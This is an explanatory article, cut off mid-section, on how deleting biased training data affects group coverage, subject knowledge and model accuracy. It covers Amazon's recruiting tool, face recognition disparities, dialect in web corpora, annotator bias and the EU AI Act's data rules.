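# Removing biased training data without losing useful data in machine learning

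## What biased training data is and what removing it costs

In machine learning, a program picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote by hand. The examples are the training data, and the resulting program is a model. People produce most training data by writing web pages, taking photographs or making decisions that an employer keeps on file. The data can contain their prejudices, and a model can learn them. Developers respond by deleting part of the data, making part of it count for less in training, or rewriting it. Deletion is the most direct remedy, but a rule that removes abuse aimed at a group usually also removes some harmless text about that group.

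### How a model learns from data

Most current systems are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, or "weights". During training, the network produces an output for each example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce any error. It does this in the same way whether the pattern in the data is a rule of grammar or a stereotype. If most sentences about nurses in the data continue with "she", the algorithm shifts the weights towards "she" because that lowers the error.

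In many tasks, each example comes with a label, the answer that the model should learn to give, such as "smiling" for a photograph or a score for a job application. The people who supply labels are called annotators. Language models first train on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. This stage needs no labels because the next word of the text serves as the answer. It produces a base model. Later training, called post-training, shapes how the model answers, for example by using human ratings.

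Nobody can read a corpus of that size, so developers rely on filters, which are automatic rules or models that decide which documents to remove. Some filters look for words on a list, and others give each document a score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places this work before training and lists among its aims less harmful content, fewer duplicates and better representation of different topics and sources. But a filter that reduces harmful content can make representation worse, mainly by flagging harmless documents, known as false positives.

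### Three ways data can be biased

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which adding data fixes one biased model but not another. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds pictures of women until there are as many as of men, and the detector improves. Her colleague's model predicts job candidates' suitability from ratings that people gave them, and it finds women suitable much less often than men. He also adds many more women, but the gap remains. The smile detector had too few examples of women, while the hiring model learned from ratings that were unfairly low for women, and the new examples came with ratings from the same source.

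Training data can contain prejudice, leave people out, or have labels that reflect the labellers' judgements. Prejudiced content includes text that demeans or stereotypes a group, as well as records of decisions that treated a group unfairly. Such content can be accurate. Suresh and Guttag note that women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" that matched that figure would show almost only men. Whether the search should match it is a question about values that inspecting the data can't answer.

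Training data has poor coverage when too little of it comes from or concerns a given group, dialect or subject. A smartphone app, for example, will collect too little data from older and poorer people, because they are less likely to own a smartphone. A model tends to make more errors on groups that are rare in its training data. A proportional sample does not fix this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population still supplies only 5% of the examples.

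Errors in labels are harder to see, because a label often stands in for something that nobody measured. Suresh and Guttag mention arrests as a substitute for crime, and prescribed pain medication as a substitute for a patient's pain. In text filtering, the label is usually an annotator's opinion that a sentence is offensive, which is influenced by the annotator's own assumptions.

Deleting data only helps with prejudiced content. It doesn't add people who are missing from the data, and it may remove some of the few examples that represent a small group. If a developer trains the filter on human labels, the annotators' opinions also help determine what gets removed.

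### Amazon's recruiting tool

Even prejudiced content is sometimes impossible to delete, as Amazon found with a hiring tool. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes how a team at the company began building programs in 2014 to review job applications and score candidates from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations, and each learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club.

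Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but Dastin's anonymous sources said the models could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. For example, the models already favoured verbs like "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. The models also recommended unqualified people, and their results were nearly random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

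Amazon could not have solved the problem by deleting prejudiced résumés and retraining, because no single résumé in the archive was prejudiced. A man's application for an engineering job is an ordinary and accurate document, and the tilt towards men existed only in the archive as a whole. Deleting every résumé with the word "women's" would have removed women from the data. Deleting men's résumés until the numbers matched would have evened the count, but any preference in the company's earlier choices would have survived in the remaining records, as it did for Suresh and Guttag's second engineer. A clean subset would have had to consist of decisions from a fair process, and Amazon had no record of whom it would have attracted and hired over those ten years without the imbalance. Goodman argues more generally in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the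 American Civil Liberties Union, that software looking for résumés that resemble past ones is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

Some bias is easier to remove from web text. A page of racial abuse is prejudiced by itself, so a developer can remove it without touching anything else. But a stereotype can also be spread across millions of ordinary sentences, as when nurses are always "she". As in Amazon's archive, the bias is then in the overall pattern, and no filter that judges one document at a time will find it.

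*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, June 2026) reports a ruling that Workday, which sells personnel software to other companies, must face claims that its product unlawfully screened out applicants. The ruling lets the claims proceed without deciding whether they are true.

### Harm from portrayal, and harm from treatment or absence

Researchers use "bias" to mean so many things that a developer can do little with the word alone. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that their motivations were often vague or inconsistent. It sorted them using an existing distinction between allocational and representational harms. A system causes allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups.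 It causes representational harm when it demeans a group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists. Amazon's tool risked causing allocational harm. A chatbot that repeats an ethnic slur causes representational harm, even if no one loses a job because of it. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harms as a motive, and four proposed a way to measure or reduce them.

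The absence of a group from the data does not fit neatly into this division. Blodgett and colleagues count it as representational, along with systems that work less well for some groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) cite the same paper but count underrepresentation as allocational in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, a survey and test of the filters that developers apply to pretraining data. For someone deciding whether to delete data, a more useful distinction is whether deletion would help. Deletion can reduce harm from how the data portrays a group, but it may leave harm from unequal treatment or absence unchanged or make it worse. A team that reports "less bias" after filtering may have reduced the first kind of harm and increased the second without noticing. This is a good reason to follow the recommendation of Blodgett and colleagues and write down which behaviour of the system is harmful,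 in what way, to whom and why.

### How a filter shrinks a group's share

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, 20,000 of which mention a certain group. A filter for abusive language removes 20% of those 20,000 documents and 5% of the rest.

| | Mention the group | All others | Total | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.00% |
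| Removed | 4,000 | 49,000 | 53,000 | 7.55% |
| After filtering | 16,000 | 931,000 | 947,000 | 1.69% |

The filter has removed about a twentieth of the corpus but a fifth of the documents that mention the group, so the group's share falls from 2.0% to 1.69%. If *s* is the group's share before filtering, *g* the removal rate for documents that mention it and *r* the rate for the rest, the new share is *s*(1 − *g*) / [*s*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)]. The share changes only if *g* and *r* differ. Removing the same number of documents at random (53,000, or 5.3%) would have left the group's share at about 2.0%.

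A falling share does not prove that the filter made mistakes, because people write more abuse about some groups than about others. If all 4,000 deleted documents were abusive, many developers would call the result a success. Suppose instead that 1,000 were abusive and 3,000 were news stories, memoirs and health advice. A filter that kept those 3,000 would have left the group with 19,000 documents out of 950,000, which is exactly 2.0%. Somebody has to read a sample of what the filter removed to tell these cases apart.

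### Four costs of deletion

Deletion can cost a developer quantity of data, coverage of groups, knowledge of subjects and the model's ability to recognise prejudice.

How much data a filter removes depends heavily on its purpose. Filters for language, repetition and general quality remove the most. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) estimate that one standard filtered corpus keeps roughly 1 to 2% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained models of several sizes on a small sample of the archive and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, but models with 330 million or more weights did best on the unfiltered sample, given enough passes over the data. For the whole archive, they project that filtering stops helping at around 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic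 operations, some 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs, so for now developers lack the compute to make good use of most of the discarded text.

Filters aimed at prejudice remove far less. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests on web pages, lists of banned words and toxicity classifiers (models that score how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or threatening) removed between 0.1% and 4.2% of the mentions of named people, depending on the filter and the group. Even a loss that small can have a measurable effect in a small corpus. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on a small corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them reduced the model's bias significantly and hurt its performance slightly. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences from the full corpus instead, as a size-matched control, hurt performance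 just as much but did not reduce bias as much. The performance loss therefore came from having less text, and the drop in bias came from what the toxic sentences contained. This is fair evidence that deleting toxic text can reduce bias, at least at small scale.

The invented corpus illustrates a loss of coverage. One filter that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested, a widely used list of mostly sexual words, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. By their counts, this lowers Western women's share of all mentions from 17.3% to 17.0%, a much smaller drop than in the invented corpus. But an average over such a broad group can hide larger losses in narrower ones. The occupation that the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, which is not among their most common occupations in the unfiltered data.

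A model loses knowledge of a subject when the deleted documents were its main source on it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) deliberately removed medical text from pretraining as a test case for suppressing unwanted abilities. In their largest models, filtering individual tokens (words or pieces of words) set back learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. A filter for prejudice also removes knowledge, though by accident and on a smaller scale. When Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran several filters over web text in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a toxicity classifier flagged a sentence about how clinicians scrape a wart to examine it. An annotator wanted to keep the sentence because it could help people who have the condition. Across a sample of 500 sentences, the two annotators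 would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the figure doesn't estimate the error rate in a whole corpus, but it does show that the wart sentence was not an isolated case.

Even a filter with no false positives could weaken a model's ability to recognise prejudice. A model that has seen little hateful text has had little chance to learn what such text looks like, and moderators may want to use that model to find it. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a study by Longpre and colleagues (2024) in which removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at classifying toxicity. Better filters reduce the accidental loss of groups and subjects, but they don't prevent this loss, so a developer who needs the ability has to keep some of the hateful text or restore it later.

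Because of these drawbacks, a developer should check which groups are underrepresented before deleting anything, since losing 20% of the documents about a group matters more when there are two thousand than when there are two million. The developer should then decide what counts as prejudice and who will label it, and only then choose a filter and its threshold, the score at which it removes a document. Once the filter runs, the developer can measure which groups it removes, then train models on the filtered and unfiltered data to see what each gains and loses. Those measurements help the developer judge the alternatives: removing fewer examples and reweighting the rest, rewriting or tagging text and adding more, or keeping prejudiced text and correcting the model afterwards. Every step involves value judgments. Setting a threshold, for example, means deciding how many harmless pages about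 a group to give up to remove one abusive page, a question with no technical answer.

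## Checking who is missing from the data

Training data can cover a group poorly even before a developer filters it, as with the smartphone app that collects too little data from older and poorer people. Whether more data would help depends on what causes the model's errors on that group.

### Why a model makes more errors on some groups

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split the gap between two groups' error rates into bias, variance and noise. These are statistical terms, and "bias" here does not mean prejudice. They are defined using two predictions, the main and the optimal. If we drew many training sets of the same size from the same source and trained one model on each, the main prediction for a given person would be the answer that most of the models gave. The optimal prediction is the best possible guess from the information on record.

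- Noise is the error that remains even with the optimal prediction.
- Bias is the error that arises where the main prediction differs from the optimal one.
- Variance is the error that arises where individual models differ from the main prediction.

A group's expected error is the sum of the three, so the gap between groups A and B is

|(*N*<sub>A</sub> − *N*<sub>B</sub>) + (*B*<sub>A</sub> − *B*<sub>B</sub>) + (*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>)|

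where *N*, *B* and *V* stand for noise, bias and variance. For yes-or-no answers, variance counts as negative wherever the main prediction differs from the optimal one, because a model that departs from the main prediction there agrees with the optimal one. The differences can also cancel out. A group with few examples but very predictable outcomes may have the same error rate as everyone else, so equal error rates don't prove that the data covers both groups equally well.

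More data mainly reduces variance. When a group has few examples, the model's answers about it depend heavily on which ones happened to be in the training set, and adding examples makes those answers more stable. Bias differs between groups when the model is too simple to fit both, for example when it can fit only straight lines and one group's pattern is straight but the other's is curved. More examples won't fix this, so the developer needs a more flexible model. Noise differs between groups when the recorded information predicts the outcome less well for one of them. The developer then needs to record something new about each person, because adding more people with the same details would not help.

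A gap in error rates between groups can have several causes at once. Chen and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 38.8% of the men who did and 44.8% of the women. The gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, which suggests that variance caused part of it. But the researchers estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The gap was widest among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. One possible reason is that the census details explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, finer job categories would help more than extra records.

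The decomposition also implies that if noise differs between two groups, no model can equalise their errors without new information, unless it does worse than the best possible model for at least one of them. Chen and colleagues use this to argue against forcing error rates to match in fields such as medicine, where that could mean deliberately giving some patients worse predictions. They suggest first collecting more examples or measuring more about each person.

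A developer can rarely calculate all three parts. Noise and bias are defined by comparison with the best possible classifier, which *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out researchers typically don't have. Variance is easier to estimate, because a developer can retrain the model on resampled data and see how much its predictions change. The calculation also depends on the labels being correct. In Suresh and Guttag's hiring example, a model could perfectly reproduce the unfairly low ratings of women and show no gap in error.

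### Why deletion costs small groups more

Error usually falls quickly with the first examples and then more slowly. Chen and colleagues describe it with the curve *αn*<sup>−*β*</sup> + *δ*, where *n* is the number of examples from a group and *δ* is the error that would remain with unlimited data. *α* sets the size of the rest of the error, and *β* sets how fast it shrinks as *n* grows. Suppose that every group's error is 5% + 1/√*n*, where the 5% comes from noise and bias and 1/√*n* comes from variance. A developer then removes 40% of the data from every group.

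| Examples before | Error before | Examples after | Error after | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.3% | 60,000 | 5.4% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 6.0% | 6,000 | 6.3% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.2% | 600 | 9.1% | 0.9 |

The deletion multiplies the 1/√*n* part by 1/√0.6, or about 1.29, for every group. That part was only 0.3 points for the largest group, so a 29% increase hardly matters there, but it was 3.2 points for the smallest. The gap between the two groups grows from less than 3 points to more than 3.5. A developer who tracked only each group's share of the data would see no change, because the filter removed the same fraction of every group. The damage is also hard to undo, because halving the variance part of a group's error takes four times as many examples.

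The example assumes that a model learns about a group only from that group's own data, which is usually too pessimistic. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, errors rose for both groups because neither model could learn from the other group's data. Patterns shared between groups can therefore partly make up for missing data, but they help less with whatever is particular to the missing group, such as the grammar of a dialect.

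A small group doesn't always have the highest error either. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients from their clinical notes. Hispanic patients made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients 70.8%, yet the model had its lowest error on Hispanic patients. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Counting the patients in each group helps a developer decide where to look for errors, but only testing the model can confirm them.

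### Photographs of faces and skin

A test can miss these errors if the test data has the same gaps as the training data. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two collections of photographs that researchers used to test face software. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. If a program got 1% of lighter-skinned faces wrong and 20% of darker-skinned ones, its overall error would be 3.6% on the second collection but 10.5% on an even mix.

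Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They labelled each face by gender and by skin type, using a scale from dermatology, and tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Averaging the results by gender alone, or by skin type alone, would have hidden part of that difference. The companies had not published their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not establish how much of the gap came from missing faces.

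Those results are now out of date, and they concern guessing gender, which is a different task from recognizing whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in 2019 that the accuracy of most face recognition algorithms varied between demographic groups. Many wrongly matched photographs of different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms from Asian developers did not have such a large gap between Asian and white faces. This fits the idea that the training data was partly responsible, though NIST did not test for causes.

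NIST still runs these evaluations, and its *FRTE Demographics* has a table, last updated on 5 March 2025, showing how the two basic recognition errors (missing a true match and accepting a false one) vary by age, sex and race. The differences depend so much on the algorithm that no single current figure describes the whole field. In a set of slides, NIST shows broad gains in the algorithms that one supplier submitted between 2017 and 2026, and warns that customers may keep using an old version. For the related task of estimating age, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that demographic gaps are shrinking among the newest algorithms.

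The errors can still have serious consequences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026 that involved a mistaken match. Police held one woman, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Better training data can make false matches less likely, but the police already had the evidence to reject this one.

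In medical imaging, equal numbers from each group are not enough either. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compares ways of reducing group differences on seven image datasets, two of them of skin conditions. HAM10000 has about 10,000 images, 71% of younger patients and 29% of older ones. Fitz17k has about 17,000 images and is almost balanced by skin type, with 48% lighter and 52% darker skin. Models' predictions clearly differed by age in HAM10000 and by skin type in Fitz17k, so the researchers chose to study those groups.

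Developers can check how many examples of each outcome such a dataset has for each group. Only 13.5% of the Fitz17k images, roughly 2,300 across all skin types, show malignant conditions, and those are the examples from which a model learns to spot cancer. Image quality could matter too. Tan and colleagues did not try to trace each gap to one source, because their datasets combine several problems. They also tested large models that handle both images and text, and found that size was only weakly related to fairness, so a developer can't count on a bigger model to close the gap.

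### African American Language in web text

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, which many Black Americans use. For example, "He be driving" means that he drives habitually. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open pretraining corpora for African American Language, using a classifier that scores how closely a text resembles the language of African American users on Twitter. The classifier picked out 0.07% of the 365 million web documents in C4. The share was highest, at 0.18%, in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus. It was 0.007% in the original RedPajama and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages.

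Even these figures probably overstate the amount of genuine dialect. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics or language technology read 1,054 of the C4 texts the classifier selected. They found recognisable features of African American Language in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier assigned a 50% to 60% probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23.0% of those to which it assigned at least 90%. Many of the wrongly selected pages were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, which contain words common in the dialect but none of its grammar.

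The readers judged that 51% of the C4 texts with the features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-generated, while others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12% of the documents the classifier selected from C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which are a real part of Black culture but a poor guide to how people talk.

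The classifier gave about 60,000 documents in C4 a probability of at least 50%. Applying the readers' verdicts at each probability level suggests that roughly 25,000 of these contain African American Language and perhaps 12,000, or about one in every 30,000 documents in C4, are by native speakers. The estimate leaves out documents that scored below 50%, so the true number could be several times higher, but the dialect would still be very rare.

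The readers also rated 24.5% of the texts with dialect features in C4 as reinforcing stereotypes. This figure deserves less weight because the readers hardly agreed on which texts did so. They agreed much more on whether a native speaker had written a text.

Filters cause part of the shortage, since most of those Deas and colleagues tested favour mainstream English. But the choice of sources may matter more. Transcripts of everyday conversation are rare online, so a developer who collects only web pages will miss most of the dialect even with a lenient filter. Adding more web pages could therefore increase the count without adding much natural speech.

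### How to check coverage

A coverage check begins with a reference population, the people or texts the developer compares the data with. For a hospital's diagnostic tool, the obvious choice is the hospital's patients, who may be older and sicker than the country as a whole. The choice is harder for a general language model. Deas and colleagues compare their corpora with the US population, but not all African Americans speak the dialect, and those who do also write in mainstream English. Developers therefore should not expect the dialect's share of web text to equal African Americans' share of the census. A developer could instead compare the data with the model's expected users, or set a minimum amount of text for the model to learn the dialect from. Who counts as missing depends on this choice, so it is best to write down the choice and the reason for it before counting anything.

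The count should include absolute numbers as well as shares, because the error curve depends on how many examples a group has. It should also cover combinations of attributes, such as older women or darker-skinned men, and break each group down by outcome and by source. A model learns different things from two thousand song lyrics than from two thousand conversations. Someone who knows the group well should read a sample, as the native speakers did for C4. If the developer keeps these counts, they can judge every later deletion against them.

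Next, the developer trains a model and measures its error on each group. A test set that mirrors the population often has too few people from small groups to measure their error accurately. If a model's true error on a group is 8%, an estimate from 100 examples of that group can easily be off by 5 percentage points. With 1,000 examples, the margin is less than 2 points. It therefore makes sense to include extra examples of small groups in the test set and report their results separately.

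The developer can then train on a quarter, half and all of the data, several times each, and plot every group's error. If a group's error is still falling when all the data is used, more data of the same kind would help and deleting some would probably hurt. If the curve is flat, the error is more likely to come from the model or from something not recorded in the data. Training a large language model this many times would cost too much, so developers have to use small models and accept that larger ones may behave differently.

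Often the data doesn't record the attribute. Web pages rarely state the author's ethnicity, and many medical images come without a skin type. The most reliable remedy is to ask a sample of the people concerned to report it, if the developer can reach them. Failing that, annotators can label something visible, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with skin type. This measures appearance, which is not the same as ethnicity but may have more effect on how accurately a system classifies images.

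For millions of documents, only an automatic classifier is practical, and its raw count needs correcting. The developer has to estimate the classifier's precision, the share of selected documents that really belong to the group, and its recall, the share of the group's documents that it finds. The corrected number is

documents selected × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a classifier selects 1,000 documents as coming from a group, with a precision of 40% and a recall of 50%. About 400 of them are actually from the group, and since the classifier finds only half of the group's documents, the best estimate of the total is 800. Reading a sample of the selected documents is enough to estimate precision. Recall is much harder to measure for a rare group. If one document in 10,000 comes from the group, a random sample of 50,000 would contain only about five. An easier test is to run the classifier on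 texts known to come from the group, such as interview transcripts, although it may do better or worse on web pages.

If none of these methods works, the developer should report the group's coverage as unknown. The developer can still look for topics on which the model makes unusually many errors, then check which people those topics concern. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they sorted clinical notes by topic and found large differences among cancer patients, though they already knew each patient's ethnic group.

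### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make parts of this check compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment tools and many medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, training and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must suit the people, place and setting for which the system is intended, so the system's purpose determines the reference population. Companies must also state what they assume the data measures, examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination, and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. They may combine datasets to meet these requirements, so one dataset can make up for gaps in another.

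The law sets no minimum number or share. Technical standards could define "sufficiently representative" more precisely, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one relevant standard as published, and it covers quality management. Until more are published, companies have to decide what is sufficient and be able to defend that decision.

Article 10 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

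Checking for bias may require sensitive personal information, which EU data protection law normally restricts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an unofficial annotated copy of the new rule on this subject, the restricted categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not restricted categories, so companies can record them under the ordinary rules for personal data.

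The permission to use sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias was originally in Article 10. The 2026 regulation moved it to Article 4a, which already applies, and extended it from providers of high-risk systems to other developers and users of AI. They may use sensitive data only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company must secure the data, restrict access to it, keep it from other parties and record why it was needed. It must delete the data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A developer who expects to filter the data again should save anonymous group totals before deleting the sensitive data, so that the next count can be compared with them.

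## Deciding and labelling what counts as prejudice

A coverage check shows which groups a deletion could hurt, but not which documents to delete. Choosing those documents requires a written definition of prejudice. Annotators apply the definition to thousands of examples, and a filter trained on their labels then classifies billions of other documents. The developer chooses the definition, the annotators, their instructions, the rule for settling disagreements and the quantity that the filter predicts. People with different values would make these choices differently, so their filters would remove different documents.

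### Writing the definition

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) showed annotators 15 short posts. The researchers classed one of them, "Where is white history month?", as anti-Black. A developer would keep this post if their definition of prejudice covered only slurs, threats and claims that a group is inferior, but would delete it if the definition included resentment of minorities. More data can't show which definition is right. Some people would call the post a political opinion and see deleting it as removing one side of an argument.

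Stranisci and colleagues compared three guardrails, which are models that check what users send to a chatbot and what it answers. Each came with its own written list of harms. Meta took the 14 categories for its Llama-Guard from its usage policy. MD-Judge, from a research project, has 66 categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can also call a text "controversial" if its safety depends on context or policy. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

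κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60 on about 308,000 sentences from the web. Llama-Guard's kappa was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard.

The guardrails also flagged different kinds of content. Among sentences that four pretraining filters had all let through, 69% of Llama-Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, three quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity or the way a text represents people, and 23% of Qwen3Guard's concerned politically sensitive topics. The three models were trained on different data, so their definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. But Llama-Guard's flags match Meta's list, which gives a lot of weight to intellectual property and privacy.

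### What annotators know about dialect

Annotators can misapply even a clear definition if they don't know the dialect they are reading. Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's parent company, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. Speakers of African American English understand both sentences as harmless.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for the source of such scores in two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train classifiers. Paid online workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one and 100,000 in the other. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection or "abusive" in the larger one. The correlations were 0.42 and 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

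The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and counted how often it gave that label to tweets that the annotators had not labelled that way. They compared the results for tweets in African American English and in "White-aligned" English, their term for language typical of white Twitter users.

| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
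| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy hid the problem, since the classifier trained on the smaller collection was right about 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of those in White-aligned English. This is probably because most tweets in African American English in that collection were labelled "offensive", so a classifier could score well on them by flagging nearly all of them. On 56 million other tweets, it was more than twice as likely to call tweets in African American English offensive as those in White-aligned English. Treating this difference as bias assumes that neither dialect is more offensive on average, which the researchers did not test.

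In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets and found systematic racial bias in all five classifiers, so one careless labelling team can't explain these results.

Better instructions can reduce the bias. Sap and colleagues collected new labels for 1,351 tweets from three separate groups of annotators, five per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, and the researchers asked the third to consider the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

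| What annotators knew | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions except the one from 26.9% to 23.2% were statistically significant. But the wording of the question had a larger effect. Among annotators who saw only the tweet, asking "could this offend anyone?" instead of "does this offend you?" raised the share of "yes" answers by almost 16 percentage points. A developer who wants to catch everything that might hurt somebody may pick the broader question, but would then delete more harmless text written in dialect.

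The experiment doesn't prove the lower figures are correct. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, telling annotators the dialect takes very little effort and gives them information that a speaker of the dialect would already have.

### How annotators' attitudes affect their labels

Annotators who understand a post equally well may still judge it differently because of their beliefs. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their views. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing but no slurs.

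Annotators' beliefs strongly predicted how they rated the anti-Black posts. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Conservative annotators also rated the posts as less racist (−0.44), while those who believed that hate speech does harm rated them as more racist (0.53). Annotators' race mattered much less. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, the posts averaged 3.85 among Black annotators and 3.59 among white ones. A racially mixed group of annotators can therefore still produce one-sided labels if its members think alike.

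Annotators' attitudes explained much less about their ratings of the dialect posts. The correlation between racist beliefs and rating those posts as racist was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white annotators did not differ in how offensive they found these posts. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in African American English as somewhat more offensive and more racist, but some of those posts also contained vulgar words. So attitudes seem to matter more when annotators miss abuse than when they wrongly flag dialect.

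The scale for measuring racist beliefs also involves a value judgement. It counts both resentment of minorities and denial that racial inequality exists, but some people would call the denial a mistaken or even correct opinion about society rather than racism.

Attitudes could also pass from annotators into a filter. Perspective's scores for the anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on the scale and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call this part a pilot study.

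Some dataset creators try to avoid such variation by giving annotators detailed definitions or by choosing annotators with liberal views. This probably makes the labels more consistent, but they can still all be biased in the same direction. Sap and colleagues note that researchers have also found bias against African American English in some of these datasets. They recommend reporting annotators' attitudes and demographics with the data, so that anyone who trains a filter on the labels can see whose judgements it will learn.

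### Merging disagreements

Most datasets of offensive language keep only one label per document, usually the one that most annotators chose. Suppose five annotators label three posts about a group, and only annotator E belongs to that group.

| Post | A, B, C and D | E | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open abuse | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive |
| Coded insult that only the group recognises | Harmless | Offensive | Harmless |
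| Greeting with a slur that the group has reclaimed | Offensive | Harmless | Offensive |

A filter trained on the majority labels will learn to keep the insult and delete the greeting. Leaving E out would not change any labels, so the developer gains nothing from recruiting someone who understands the posts.

Recruiting more annotators in the same proportions makes this worse. If 20% of all annotators recognise the insult, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators will flag it about 6% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 0.04%. A larger panel reflects the whole pool more reliably, and most of the pool does not recognise the insult.

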